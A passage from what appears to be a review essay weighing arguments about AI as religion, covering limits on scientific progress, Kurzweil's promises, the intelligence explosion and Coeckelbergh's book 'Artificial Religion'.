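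He also argues, without appealing to anyone's motives, that progress is not accelerating everywhere. He says science has made no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008 and still can't explain how brains produce minds. He overstates the case on cancer, since drugs that enlist the immune system have kept some patients with advanced melanoma alive for years. But his general point is sound, and it weakens Kurzweil's promise that science is about to conquer death. It does little to weaken the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, since machines could become far better at designing machines even if schizophrenia remained a mystery. His complaints that AI uses a great deal of energy, displaces workers and helps governments watch their citizens are equally serious whether or not people worship it.

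*Artificial Religion*, by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, argues that ideas about AI descend from religious ones. In his endorsement, Charles Ess of the University of Oslo credits the book with revealing how religious traditions and stories "fundamentally shape" the hopes and fears in today's debates about AI. Geraci, who also endorses the book, calls the religion of AI one of the major drivers of twenty-first-century culture. Such a claim can be true and important without debunking anything. If old stories have taught people to expect a saviour or a destroyer, they may overlook less dramatic possibilities, such as a machine that is very useful and occasionally disastrous. That is a good reason to examine the stories, and someone who expects superintelligence could accept it as readily as someone who doesn't.
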